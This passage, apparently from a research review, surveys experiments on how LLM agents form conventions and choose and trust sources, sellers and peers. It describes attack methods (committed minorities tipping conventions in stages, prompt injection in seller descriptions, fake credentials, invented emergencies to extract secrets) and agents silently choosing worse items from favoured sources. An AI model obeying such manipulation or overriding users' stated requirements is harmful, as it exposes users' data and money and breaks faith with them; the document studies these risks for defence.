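A small experiment may also give the wrong idea of how a large population will behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), as described by Anagnou and Salge, used eleven pairs of competing words and four models. To study populations too large to run directly, the researchers recorded how often each model chose each word after each possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities.

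Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Larger populations had stronger group preferences. Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

In large groups, adaptation can also produce the same winning convention every time, so repeating an experiment with fresh groups is a limited way to distinguish adaptation from a shared prior. Anagnou and Salge argue that such a regularity no longer counts as a norm, because populations that start under the same conditions never reach the alternative. An overseer who sees two dozen agents split evenly between two signals may therefore learn little about what ten thousand will do.

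### Cheaper ways to overturn a convention

The critical mass measured in a simple two-way contest can overstate how secure a convention is. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) estimated this critical mass for every pair of words in sets such as names of emotions. They used a mathematical model of very large groups, based on the choices of four language models. For one pair, with a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move the population from one word to the other, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. For some pairs, no committed group of any size could bring about the change.

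An attacker may be able to get around such a barrier in stages. Suppose moving travel agents from "steward" to "concierge" takes a committed group of 40%, but moving them from "steward" to "host" takes 10% and from "host" to "concierge" takes 15%. The same committed agents could promote "host" until everyone used it and then switch to "concierge", without ever exceeding 15% of the group. Flint and colleagues found real routes of this kind, including some to words that a direct challenge could never establish.

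Fewer than 10% of the two-step routes were shortcuts, meaning their thresholds added up to less than the direct route's. That is a smaller share than if the same thresholds had been distributed at random. The shortcuts tended to pass through the same few words, so a defender could watch for those words. Having a third word available could also lower the barrier, even if no one promoted it.

An attacker's position matters as well as its numbers. In the experiments described so far on overturning conventions, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours in a network, again using choice probabilities taken from four models. They measured critical mass in networks of 10,000 agents. In the most uneven network, where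 a few agents had many connections and most had few, the median critical mass was:

- 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions;
- 16% when they held random positions;
- 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

Well-connected agents are influential largely because they take part in more interactions. If agents traded through a few large marketplaces, controlling those marketplaces could give more influence than running thousands of ordinary agents.

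Even with random placement, a network often made a convention easier to overturn. For the stronger words in groups running Microsoft's Phi-4, the median critical mass fell from 29% when everyone could meet to 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For the stronger words in groups running Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%. Networks also changed which word won in two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. With GPT-4o, for example, "she" beat "he" when everyone could meet, but usually lost when each agent had four neighbours.

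Disagreement can also be hard to detect in a network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 games with 16 agents each, in which every agent had three neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten interactions. In networks made up of tight clusters, neighbours ended up matching about nine times in ten, but different clusters often kept different letters. An overseer who sampled pairs of neighbours could easily mistake this for a single convention. The agents that linked clusters matched less often than the others because their neighbours in different clusters used conflicting letters.

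The same study compared two explanations of how agents choose, either by picking the letter their partners have recently used most or by picking the letter that has earned them the most points. The first explanation fitted better at every memory length. This resembles the role of expectations in Lewis's account of convention, at least as far as behaviour goes. It also helps explain why committed agents are effective, since they change what everyone else expects.

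### Groups that mix models

Companies will not all use the same model, so a convention has to spread between different models. Minegishi and colleagues tested groups of 24 agents, with eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and the researchers first filled that memory with a meaningless label unique to the agent's model. At every step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families.

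In every family, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models and two labels, the stronger model's label won 67% of trials in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% in Claude 5 and 83% in Qwen 3.5, against 50% by chance. The labels were meaningless, so the stronger model's label could not have won by being more accurate. When the researchers combined three models of similar size from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear leader.

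Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how consistently each model repeats what it has mostly heard. Suppose 12 of the 20 labels in an agent's memory are the same. A model that follows its memory loosely says that label about 60% of the time, while one that follows the majority says it nearly always. They give each model a strength, w, and model the growth rate of label k as

w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²

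where x_k is the label's current share of what agents say, w_k is the strength of the model that started with it, and the sum runs over all the labels. The estimated strengths for the three Gemma 4 models were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the total, the large model's label grows at a rate of 0.13, the medium model's grows at 0.05 and the small model's shrinks at 0.18, where one unit of time is how long agents take to replace their memories. A small initial advantage therefore builds up, and the large Gemma model won 78% of its trials. The formula's predictions for single rounds correlated with the measured changes at 0.65, so chance still matters a good deal.

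Unlike a committed minority, these agents were not told to hold their position, and even the winning model's agents wavered before the group reached consensus. In a market that mixes strong and weak models, the customers of the strongest model could set the convention for everyone without anyone intending it.

### From arbitrary labels to trust

These naming-game experiments support the claim that agents can come to share a signal, but they do not test conventions about whom to trust. All the players want to match, and nobody profits by using a label dishonestly, as a swindler would by posing as a "steward". The experiments don't show whether agents would use a shared signal to accept or reject partners, or whether they would drop it once it began to cost them money.

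*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied a less arbitrary choice, in which identical agents in a group each supported one of two opinions. A group that moved towards one opinion if it started evenly split could end up supporting the other if enough members held that one at the start. This depended on the model and the opinions. Agents may therefore follow a majority against their own leaning, which a convention about trust would often require.

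Anagnou and Salge discuss two experiments relevant to group markers, the signs by which members of a group recognise each other. In one, a simulation by Takata and colleagues, GPT-4o agents deciding whether to visit a crowded bar began using hashtags. The researchers interpreted this as a norm that strengthened the group's cohesion. Anagnou and Salge consider the evidence weak, partly because the agents may have recognised the scenario as a well-known puzzle. Sharing a hashtag also doesn't show that the agents trusted others who used it.

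An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes comes closer to gossip, since agents passed advice to newcomers. Groups of twelve agents decided how much to give one another, and the better-scoring half survived. New agents then read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations of passing on advice this way, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o.

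The other experiment on group markers, by Laurito and colleagues, is more relevant to the choice of a partner. They asked language models to choose products, research papers and films from descriptions written by people or by language models. The models preferred the machine-written descriptions more often than human raters did. Each model chose alone, so this looks like a shared prior rather than a convention. But if this preference won more business for booking agents with machine-written cards, their competitors would have a reason to write their cards the same way.

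## Choice experiments: which cues move an agent's decision

The name attached to an offer can change whether a language model picks it, even when nothing else about the offer changes. Researchers have shown this with choice experiments, which vary one cue at a time. In most of these experiments, a model chooses between websites, publishers or sellers. In a few, it chooses between agents, which is closer to the travel agent's problem.

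### Identical content under different names

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models pairs of news stories, research papers or product listings and asked them to pick the better item in each pair. The two items had equivalent content but different source names, so a model that judged only the content would have picked each source about equally often. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly favoured some sources, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in a similar order.

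Khan and colleagues suggest that this agreement comes from overlapping training data, which would make it a shared prior. They tested the simplest version of that explanation by counting how often each news outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Later training also matters, since two models with the same base model had markedly different preferences.

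The preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons between health papers, but in only 19% of comparisons between computer vision papers. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Models were therefore using a name partly as evidence of relevant expertise, which is sensible if the name indicates that expertise.

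They recognized names less consistently. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the full name, but in only 53% when shown the handle @apfactcheck. A trustworthy source can lose its advantage by appearing in an unfamiliar form. Khan and colleagues also warn that an impostor can gain an advantage by imitating a familiar form, as the fraudulent booking company in Lisbon did.

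The researchers then replaced the names with facts about the sources. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The models were much less consistent about follower counts and age. Some judged a source differently depending on whether its age was given as a founding year or as a number of years.

GPT-4.1 Mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to those with more followers when choosing between items. The match between stated and actual preferences varied widely across models and types of source. Asking an agent which sources it trusts may therefore be a poor way for its owner to predict what it will do.

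The effect persisted with real articles. For 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues gave each model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, these models often selected the right-leaning article under its new label.

### Source preferences in live search

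Real search results differ in quality as well as in source, so a popular website may offer better items. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from source. They gave twelve agent models 4,822 requests (1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for scholarly work). The agents wrote their own search queries, received up to ten results at a time, and could select several or search again.

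The researchers made the comparison fair in four steps:

1. A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the source's name or web address.
2. The researchers paired results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements.
3. They repeated each choice with the list rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared the paired results at the same position.
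4. They scored each comparison 1 if the agent selected only the first result, −1 if it selected only the second, and 0 if it selected both or neither.

Averaging these scores for each source would still be unfair, because some sources face weaker rivals. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from the results of their contests. Each source gets a rating, β, with the average source at zero. The preference score is then

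τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2))

where ν reflects how common ties are. The score is the predicted difference in selection rate between that source and an average one. For example, if β is 0.5 and ν is 2, then τ is about 0.12, so the agent should select the source's items 12 percentage points more often than an average source's.

Every model significantly preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. The models worked separately, so this agreement suggests a shared prior rather than adaptation.

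To test whether the bias could outweigh quality, the researchers paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They counted only the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavored one. It chose the worse item 19% of the time when both sources were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item had the preferred source and the worse item the disfavored one. These figures are medians across models and domains.

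Choosing the worse item isn't always a mistake. The judge saw only a title and a short extract, and an agent might reasonably give up one of the user's requirements to deal with a more reliable site. But the user didn't ask for Booking.com, so an agent that makes this trade without telling the user is substituting its own judgement for theirs.

Matched items might also differ in ways the judge missed, such as the quality of their descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore kept the titles and text of two matched items and swapped only their source labels. In shopping, models chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the preferred label. The differences were 9 to 21 points for scholarly work and 3 to 24 for accommodation, where three models' results were not statistically significant. The label itself therefore influences the choice, and it seems to do so mainly through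 the web address, because revealing the address produced most of the effect even when the researchers kept source names out of the text.

### Two ways a preference could arise

Song and colleagues tested whether training could create a preference for one retailer. They invented retailers such as Kelto and Varnis, then trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met a request. When one retailer's label appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later picked that retailer 70% to 75% of the time when choosing between equally good products. When the label appeared on the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they picked it 25% to 29% of the time.

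The models had learned a real pattern and then applied it where it no longer helped, like the travel agent that keeps relying on a cue after swindlers have copied it. The experiment shows that training can produce a source preference, but not that the preferences for Walmart or Booking.com arose this way. The result is consistent with the researchers' other finding that sources whose items met more requirements in live search tended to have higher preference scores.

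Missing information could also trigger a preference. When a product's description left out the price, some agents justified choosing a preferred retailer by saying it was usually cheap. The researchers added the same acceptable price to both products and retested five models. The preferred retailer's share fell in all five, from 88% to 59% in Tulu 3 but only from 96% to 94% in Qwen3.5-27B. Guesses about price therefore explain much of the preference in some models and very little in others.

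Training also reduced models' preference for Amazon. Three small models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equally good products. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy, and if one retailer really is more reliable, the model would learn to disregard a useful signal.

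### Why "ignore the source" does not work

Khan and colleagues told models choosing between news articles not to favour any source, but this did little to reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. Song and colleagues, by contrast, reduced a preference with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the request. Differences between the instructions explain the apparent conflict.

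A third experiment helps explain the difference. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between products in an online shop and told some of the agents what the user cared about.

| Study | What the researchers told the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Do not favour any news source | Little change, sometimes more bias |
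| Song and colleagues | The web address has no relation to the price | Preferred retailer's share changed by about 1 point or less |
| Song and colleagues | The other retailer usually sells cheaply | Preferred retailer's share fell by 7 to 23 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Prioritise price when choosing an Amazon seller | GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48% |
| Cherep and colleagues | The user doesn't trust expert recommendations | Expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect |

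Both source studies found that telling a model that sources were irrelevant didn't work. The instructions that worked mostly gave the model a new belief about a retailer or a different goal. A model that has learned to associate Walmart with low prices still does so after reading that web addresses don't matter, and it may have no other way to fill in a missing price.

The last row complicates this explanation, since that instruction also told the model to disregard something. But an endorsement is a single sentence on the page, and the agent could still compare prices and ratings without it. The model has already learned a source's reputation, so that may be harder to set aside. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same instruction about both kinds of cue.

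The counter-prompt is a poor general solution. Whoever writes it must already know which retailer the model undervalues, and its claim that this retailer is cheap may be false. When the missing facts are available, giving them to the model is safer than giving it the opposite bias.

### Fake credentials and fast replies

Sellers can also write cues themselves. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where assistant agents bought meals or building services for customers from agents representing businesses. An assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one, much as the travel agent would.

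The researchers had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The tactics included claiming fake credentials (such as a Michelin Guide listing), inventing crowds of satisfied customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection, which disguises an advertisement as an instruction to the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business, and the two smaller models were particularly susceptible to fake credentials and invented popularity.

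The result shows that some agents give weight to official-sounding language even when there is no official check behind it. These fake credentials were only words in a description, with no signature for the assistants to verify, so the experiment didn't test whether a forged cryptographic credential would fool an agent.

The order in which proposals arrived affected every model's choices. Assistants accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased model, but even in its best scenario it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues think the agents took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. If so, a fast reply helps a business by ending the search before a better candidate can answer, not by making the business seem more trustworthy.

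Customers did worse when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their welfare, measured as value minus price, fell by 4% with GPT-4o agents, 44% with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. A larger registry could therefore leave a travel agent's user worse off, even if every entry were accurate.

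Agents can also overreact to official signals. Cherep and colleagues gave 30 people and 17 models the same kind of shopping choices. A higher customer rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, which was not statistically significant. It made 14 of the models 34 to 81 points more likely to do so. Shops build rating systems to help customers judge products, so an agent that follows ratings is using a sanctioned channel. But such a strong response would make fake reviews very profitable.

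### What a cue is worth in money

Choice rates don't always show how strong a cue is. If a model chooses the product with the cue every time for two different cues, the rates can't show which cue would still work at a higher price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this by adding a sentence to one of two matched products and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They call the price increase the cue's price-equivalent.

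Across the whole study they ran 113,472 trials on seven models. For headphones, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Sentence added to the description | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|
| The top-selling model, with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% |
| A best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% |

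At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the low-stock warning about 95% of the time, but a price increase of under 2% cancelled the advantage. An expert endorsement, which the model never checked, could offset a price increase of nearly 20%, or about $26 on a $130 pair of headphones.

Paying extra for a cue can still be rational. In the earlier example of 1,000 booking agents, the forum cue raised the probability that an agent was honest from 0.80 to 0.96, which was worth 112 euros to the traveller on a 600-euro booking, or about 19% of the price. A large price-equivalent is therefore a problem only if the model gives the cue more weight than its information justifies.

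Two of the tests help separate the effect of information from the effect of presentation. When Buecheler and colleagues put the audio experts' endorsement on a coffee machine, the endorsement's value fell to 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from relevant experts, so GPT-4o was sensitive to whether the experts knew the subject. But it also paid about 22% more for headphones described as kept by nine out of ten buyers than for headphones described as returned by one in ten. Both descriptions state the same fact, so the difference can't come from information.

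The values varied widely between models. An expert endorsement had a price-equivalent of only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, although it also tended to choose the endorsed product when prices were equal. The price-equivalent depends on both the cue's influence and the model's sensitivity to price, so a low value may reflect high sensitivity to price. Values also shifted by up to about eight points when the researchers reworded the task, and each of the two product categories had only six pairs. The ranking of cues within a model is more reliable than any single percentage.

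### When the candidates are agents

These results carry over only partly to choices between agents. A travel agent choosing a booking agent from written descriptions faces much the same task as an agent choosing headphones, so praise and list order probably matter there too. The effects of learned reputation are less likely to carry over. Booking.com has appeared in training text for decades, but most booking agents are new, so their names may help them mainly by resembling familiar ones. The stakes also differ because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, receives the user's data and authority.

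*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested self-description in software tools by having two small OpenAI models choose between listings like those that providers write for a registry. Adding several kinds of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of choices by 43 or 44 percentage points. A checkable specification worked no better than a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, the models chose the first one far more often.

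Praise could even lead an agent to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. Praise raised GPT-5.4 Nano's rate of choosing a tool from 16% to 51% when the tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, as with an email tool that can reach only three people when the user needs to reach 120. Praise never had this effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language, perhaps because those mismatches are easier to notice.

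Among the defences Wang compared, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models. Putting limits in structured fields and removing the sales text worked better, raising Nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Agent cards contain free-text descriptions of skills, so they probably have the same weakness and could use the same remedy.

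In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had a host agent pick one of six partners, which they told it differed only in personality. It picked the conscientious candidate in 69% of 150 trials and never picked the agreeable one. For creative tasks, it always picked the candidate described as open to new ideas. When the researchers gave the host a personality of its own, it chose partners with similar personalities less often than chance would predict. The host seems to have treated personality as a sign of who would suit the task, although every agent ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

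Agents may also favour models from their own company. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eleven models from seven companies delegate parts of a task to one another by name. If a company had three of the eleven models, each would pick another from that company 20% of the time by chance. GPT-5.5 picked models from its own company 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though it delegated only 52 times. Some Google and DeepSeek models did so 1.5 to 1.9 times as often as expected by chance, Anthropic's were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was below chance.

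A high ratio doesn't prove favouritism, since a company's other models may be the best ones for the job. But names were a poor guide to ability in this experiment. When the models saw only names, they picked the best-performing peer for the skill they needed in 14% of delegations, compared with about 10% if they had chosen at random. When they could look up measured performance on demand, the figure rose to 30%. When the researchers instead supplied profiles drawn from companies' claims and public rankings, it was 8%. Better choices of peer did not improve the average quality of the finished work, probably in part because the models rarely delegated.

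A visible label can also produce favouritism between agents. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) showed agents true and false labels for one another's model family, and found that favouritism followed the label whether or not it was true. An agent could therefore exploit the preference by misstating its family. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that even an arbitrary group name led agents to give their own group 6 to 9 extra points. The median effect fell from about 6 points to 2 when agents could keep points for themselves, so favouritism may weaken when agents have to give something up for it.

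The evidence that models follow others from their own family is weaker. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models went along with a majority. The rate rose from 13.3% to 17.4% when the majority was identified as AI systems like the model rather than humans. It rose to 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own family, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The models' preference for machine-written descriptions, mentioned earlier, appears even when the descriptions aren't labeled as machine-written. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) compared the models' choices with those of human research assistants to check whether the machine-written text was better. The assistants generally preferred the human-written product descriptions, which suggests a bias in the models. But the assistants often preferred GPT-4's abstracts of research papers,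 so in that case the models may have been responding partly to quality.

That preference seems to be for machine writing in general. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed a later version of the experiment, in which five models judged descriptions written by all five. Models chose machine-written product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time when they had written the machine text themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across products, papers and films, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more.

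All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. A booking agent's operator would therefore not need to know which model a travel agent uses, because one machine-written description could appeal to all of them. A small hotel whose owner wrote the description could lose business to a competitor that was no better.

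## Team experiments: what agents accept from one another

After the travel agent has chosen a booking agent, it must still decide what to accept from that agent. The booking agent might ask for a passport number, report that a hotel is full, or suggest a way around the 600-euro limit. Credentials rarely settle such decisions. Agents might instead give weight to whether the other party is also an agent and whether they have dealt with it before.

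### Being a fellow agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues found that language models carried out requests from a peer agent that they resisted when the same requests reached them in other ways. The models may simply treat a teammate's message as part of the job and check it less, even if they would not say they trust the sender. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues found that telling a model it was talking to another AI did not by itself increase its trust. Describing a specific relationship, such as a long collaboration, worked better.

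A peer's explanation can matter more than its confidence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gave GPT-4o wrong answers from peers on questions where it was easily swayed. Adding a bare assertion to a peer's answer changed GPT-4o's rate of adopting it by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing the assertion with invalid or irrelevant reasoning raised adoption by 13.4 points, and wrong reasoning about the question itself raised it by another 8.8. A booking agent that gives a reason for wanting a passport number might therefore get it even if the reason is empty. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that peers' apparent intelligence and rhetorical style also affected a deciding agent's judgement.

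Agents give their own words more weight than a peer's. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) swapped the labels on two answers, so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own earlier opinion. The same text then had more influence on all three models tested. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory may therefore have an advantage over one who can only send it messages.

Training documents about a group can also affect how a model treats members of that group. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, people mostly used AI assistants to help others, and in another, people mostly used the assistants to exploit others. Each copy then played a trust game in which it had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it or keep it all.

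Both copies saw a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned substantial amounts. The copy trained on stories of exploitation sent $7.30 when the instructions called that player a person and $3.70 when they said the player was an AI-assistant user. The other copy sent about $8.60 in both cases. Marking a person's record as verified by the platform did not remove the differences between the copies, so an official check may not cancel out what a model has learned about a group. But the researchers deliberately trained these beliefs into the copies, and the experiment doesn't show that models in use have them.

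### Being told to trust

A designer can also tell one agent to trust another. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in 1,488 interaction chains (conversations between agents about a task). One agent, the custodian, held sensitive information, and another asked it for help. In one of the 19 scenarios, the custodian manages a gold company and is having dinner with a client, Jay. Its instructions list secrets it must keep, including the warehouse password, and state either that it doesn't trust Jay at all or that it trusts Jay very much. The researchers coded low trust as 0.1, default trust as 0.5 and high trust as 0.9.

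They measured over-sharing against the minimum information that the task required. To plan a budget, for example, a project manager needs the team's total payroll but not anyone's name or salary. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the custodian's final output went beyond that minimum. It rose with trust in all four models:

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
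|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The researchers call the variance of these rates across the three trust levels "authorization drift". It was 0.078 for Llama and 0.024 for GPT. The rates also varied with the software framework connecting the agents. At low trust, DeepSeek over-shared in 12% of conversations with one framework and 38% with another.

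The paradox in the paper's title is that trust is supposed to make teams both more successful and less secure. The evidence for greater success is thin, because the paper gives identical figures for Llama's success rates and over-exposure rates.

The evidence on leaks is better but may overstate the problem. The paper describes a disclosure filter whose strictness depended on the trust level, so the setup may have produced part of the increase in leaks. The measure also counted any release of sensitive information, even when sharing it might be right. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire and the manager needs an employee's help to save the gold. GPT and DeepSeek never revealed the password at low trust and always did at default and high trust, much as a sensible manager would with a distrusted and a trusted employee.

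Agents over-shared in response to 41% of urgent or out-of-scope requests and 20% of impersonation attacks, which were easier to recognize as malicious. A booking agent that invents an emergency could therefore get more information than one that crudely poses as the traveller.

Because the instructions told agents how much to trust each other, this experiment can't show whether they come to trust each other on their own. It does suggest that agents share more with those they trust, even if nobody has relaxed the confidentiality rules. This could be a particular problem in systems that also widen an agent's permissions as its trust score rises. Splitting each secret among several custodians reduced Llama's over-exposure rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%.

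### Having dealt together before

Past agreement can make an agent defer to a peer, even one that has shown no particular skill. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave small open models an invented history of quiz rounds in which peers had agreed with the model's answers anywhere from never to always. They then asked the model a new question and showed it the peers' answers.

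Peers misled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more easily if they had agreed with it before. When the model had answered correctly on its own and the peers pushed the least plausible wrong answer, it kept its answer 74% of the time if they had never agreed with it, but only 51% if they always had. A history of full agreement had a much smaller effect when the model was wrong and the peers were right, raising the share of errors it corrected from 67% to 73%.

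A partner's past agreement with a model is some evidence that the partner is accurate, if the model itself is usually right. But a dishonest booking agent could earn this kind of trust by agreeing with the travel agent on small matters before misleading it on a large one. A better record would track how the partner behaved.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had agents learn about one another through repeated negotiations. In their framework, TASMAN, five agents negotiate the terms of a project, such as its budget and location. Each has private scores for the options and a minimum total it should accept. The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, which passes if at least four of the five accept it. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The same five play 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and each carries only its trust scores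 for the others, between 0 and 1, from one game to the next.

The researchers compared three ways of forming these scores:

- **Beta reputation.** The agent counts good and bad acts in the public transcript, such as a compromise that another party confirms or an unexplained reversal, and a formula converts the counts into a score.
- **Rubric.** The agent rates each partner on five measures, such as how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities, and decides how much weight to give each measure.
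- **Free-form.** The agent chooses its own criteria and reports a score.

With the rubric and free-form methods, the new trust score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest rating.

### The beta reputation formula

The beta reputation system is an older method, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. In TASMAN's version, suppose an agent counts P good acts and N bad ones in a game. The software converts them to shares, p = P / (P + N) and n = N / (P + N), and adds these to running totals after reducing the old totals by 10%:

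good total = 0.9 × old good total + p

bad total = 0.9 × old bad total + n

trust = (good total + 1) / (good total + bad total + 2)

Both totals start at zero, so trust starts at 0.5. If the travel agent rated a booking agent this way over three jobs, it might get these results:

| Job | Good acts | Bad acts | Good total | Bad total | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
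| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.68 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.20 | 0.53 |

Each job adds one unit of evidence however many acts it contains, so the single bad act in the third job counts as much as the two good acts in the second. The 10% reduction keeps the two totals from adding up to more than 10, so even a perfect record can't raise trust above 11/12, or about 0.92.

The formula reacts slowly to a partner that turns bad after a long good record, so a swindler could exploit it for some time. Six jobs with nothing but bad acts would lower trust from the maximum to 0.53, which is still above the score of a complete stranger. A seventh would bring it below 0.5.

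### Why knowing the saboteur was not enough

By the fifth game in the main set, the agents had learned to give the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever method they used. Averaged over all 20 games, beta reputation identified the saboteur 90% to 95% of the time. The accuracy of the other methods depended more on the model. Free-form judgement identified the saboteur about 98% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash but as little as 75% for Grok 4.1 Fast, while the rubric worked better for Grok than for Gemini.

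But agents that received only the scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without them. The researchers then added instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. In a second set of games, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% with no scores to 68.5% with these instructions and either beta reputation or free-form scores. Random scores with the same instructions had no significant effect, so the benefit came from information about the partners. Gemini gained less, even though its free-form scores had been the most accurate.

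Sarker and colleagues attribute the gap to deals that narrowly failed. Every game had at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept, and the saboteur could not block one alone. But once the saboteur had voted no, one more rejection was enough to defeat the deal, and an honest agent often cast it while holding out for better terms. With trust scores, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main set and up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but its private reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it recognized that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

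Trust scores also changed what agents paid attention to. About 2% of votes discussed the proposer's credibility without the scores, compared with 91% to 99% of Grok's votes with them. Voters sometimes doubted an acceptable offer because they distrusted the agent that proposed it. This is reasonable when they can't check the offer's claims, but less reasonable when they can see every term.

These scores resemble a sanctioned channel more than an informal one because the researchers built them. The free-form criteria came from the agents themselves, but agents moved roughly 30% of the weight to different kinds of criteria between one game and the next. An overseer who learned how an agent had judged its partners in one game therefore could not assume that it would judge them the same way in the next.

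### What models say about their trust

An agent's stated trust in a partner may predict its behaviour as poorly as models' stated preferences between sources did. Buyl and colleagues studied pairs of agents running the same model: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3. They built trust by having the two agents chat, by supplying a friendly conversation they had written in advance, or by telling one agent about an existing relationship. They then measured that agent's trust in several ways:

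- an 18-question psychological questionnaire on trust in close relationships;
- investment games, with budgets from $10 to $100,000, in which the partner could return money or keep it;
- the partner's success in changing its answers to contested questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere.

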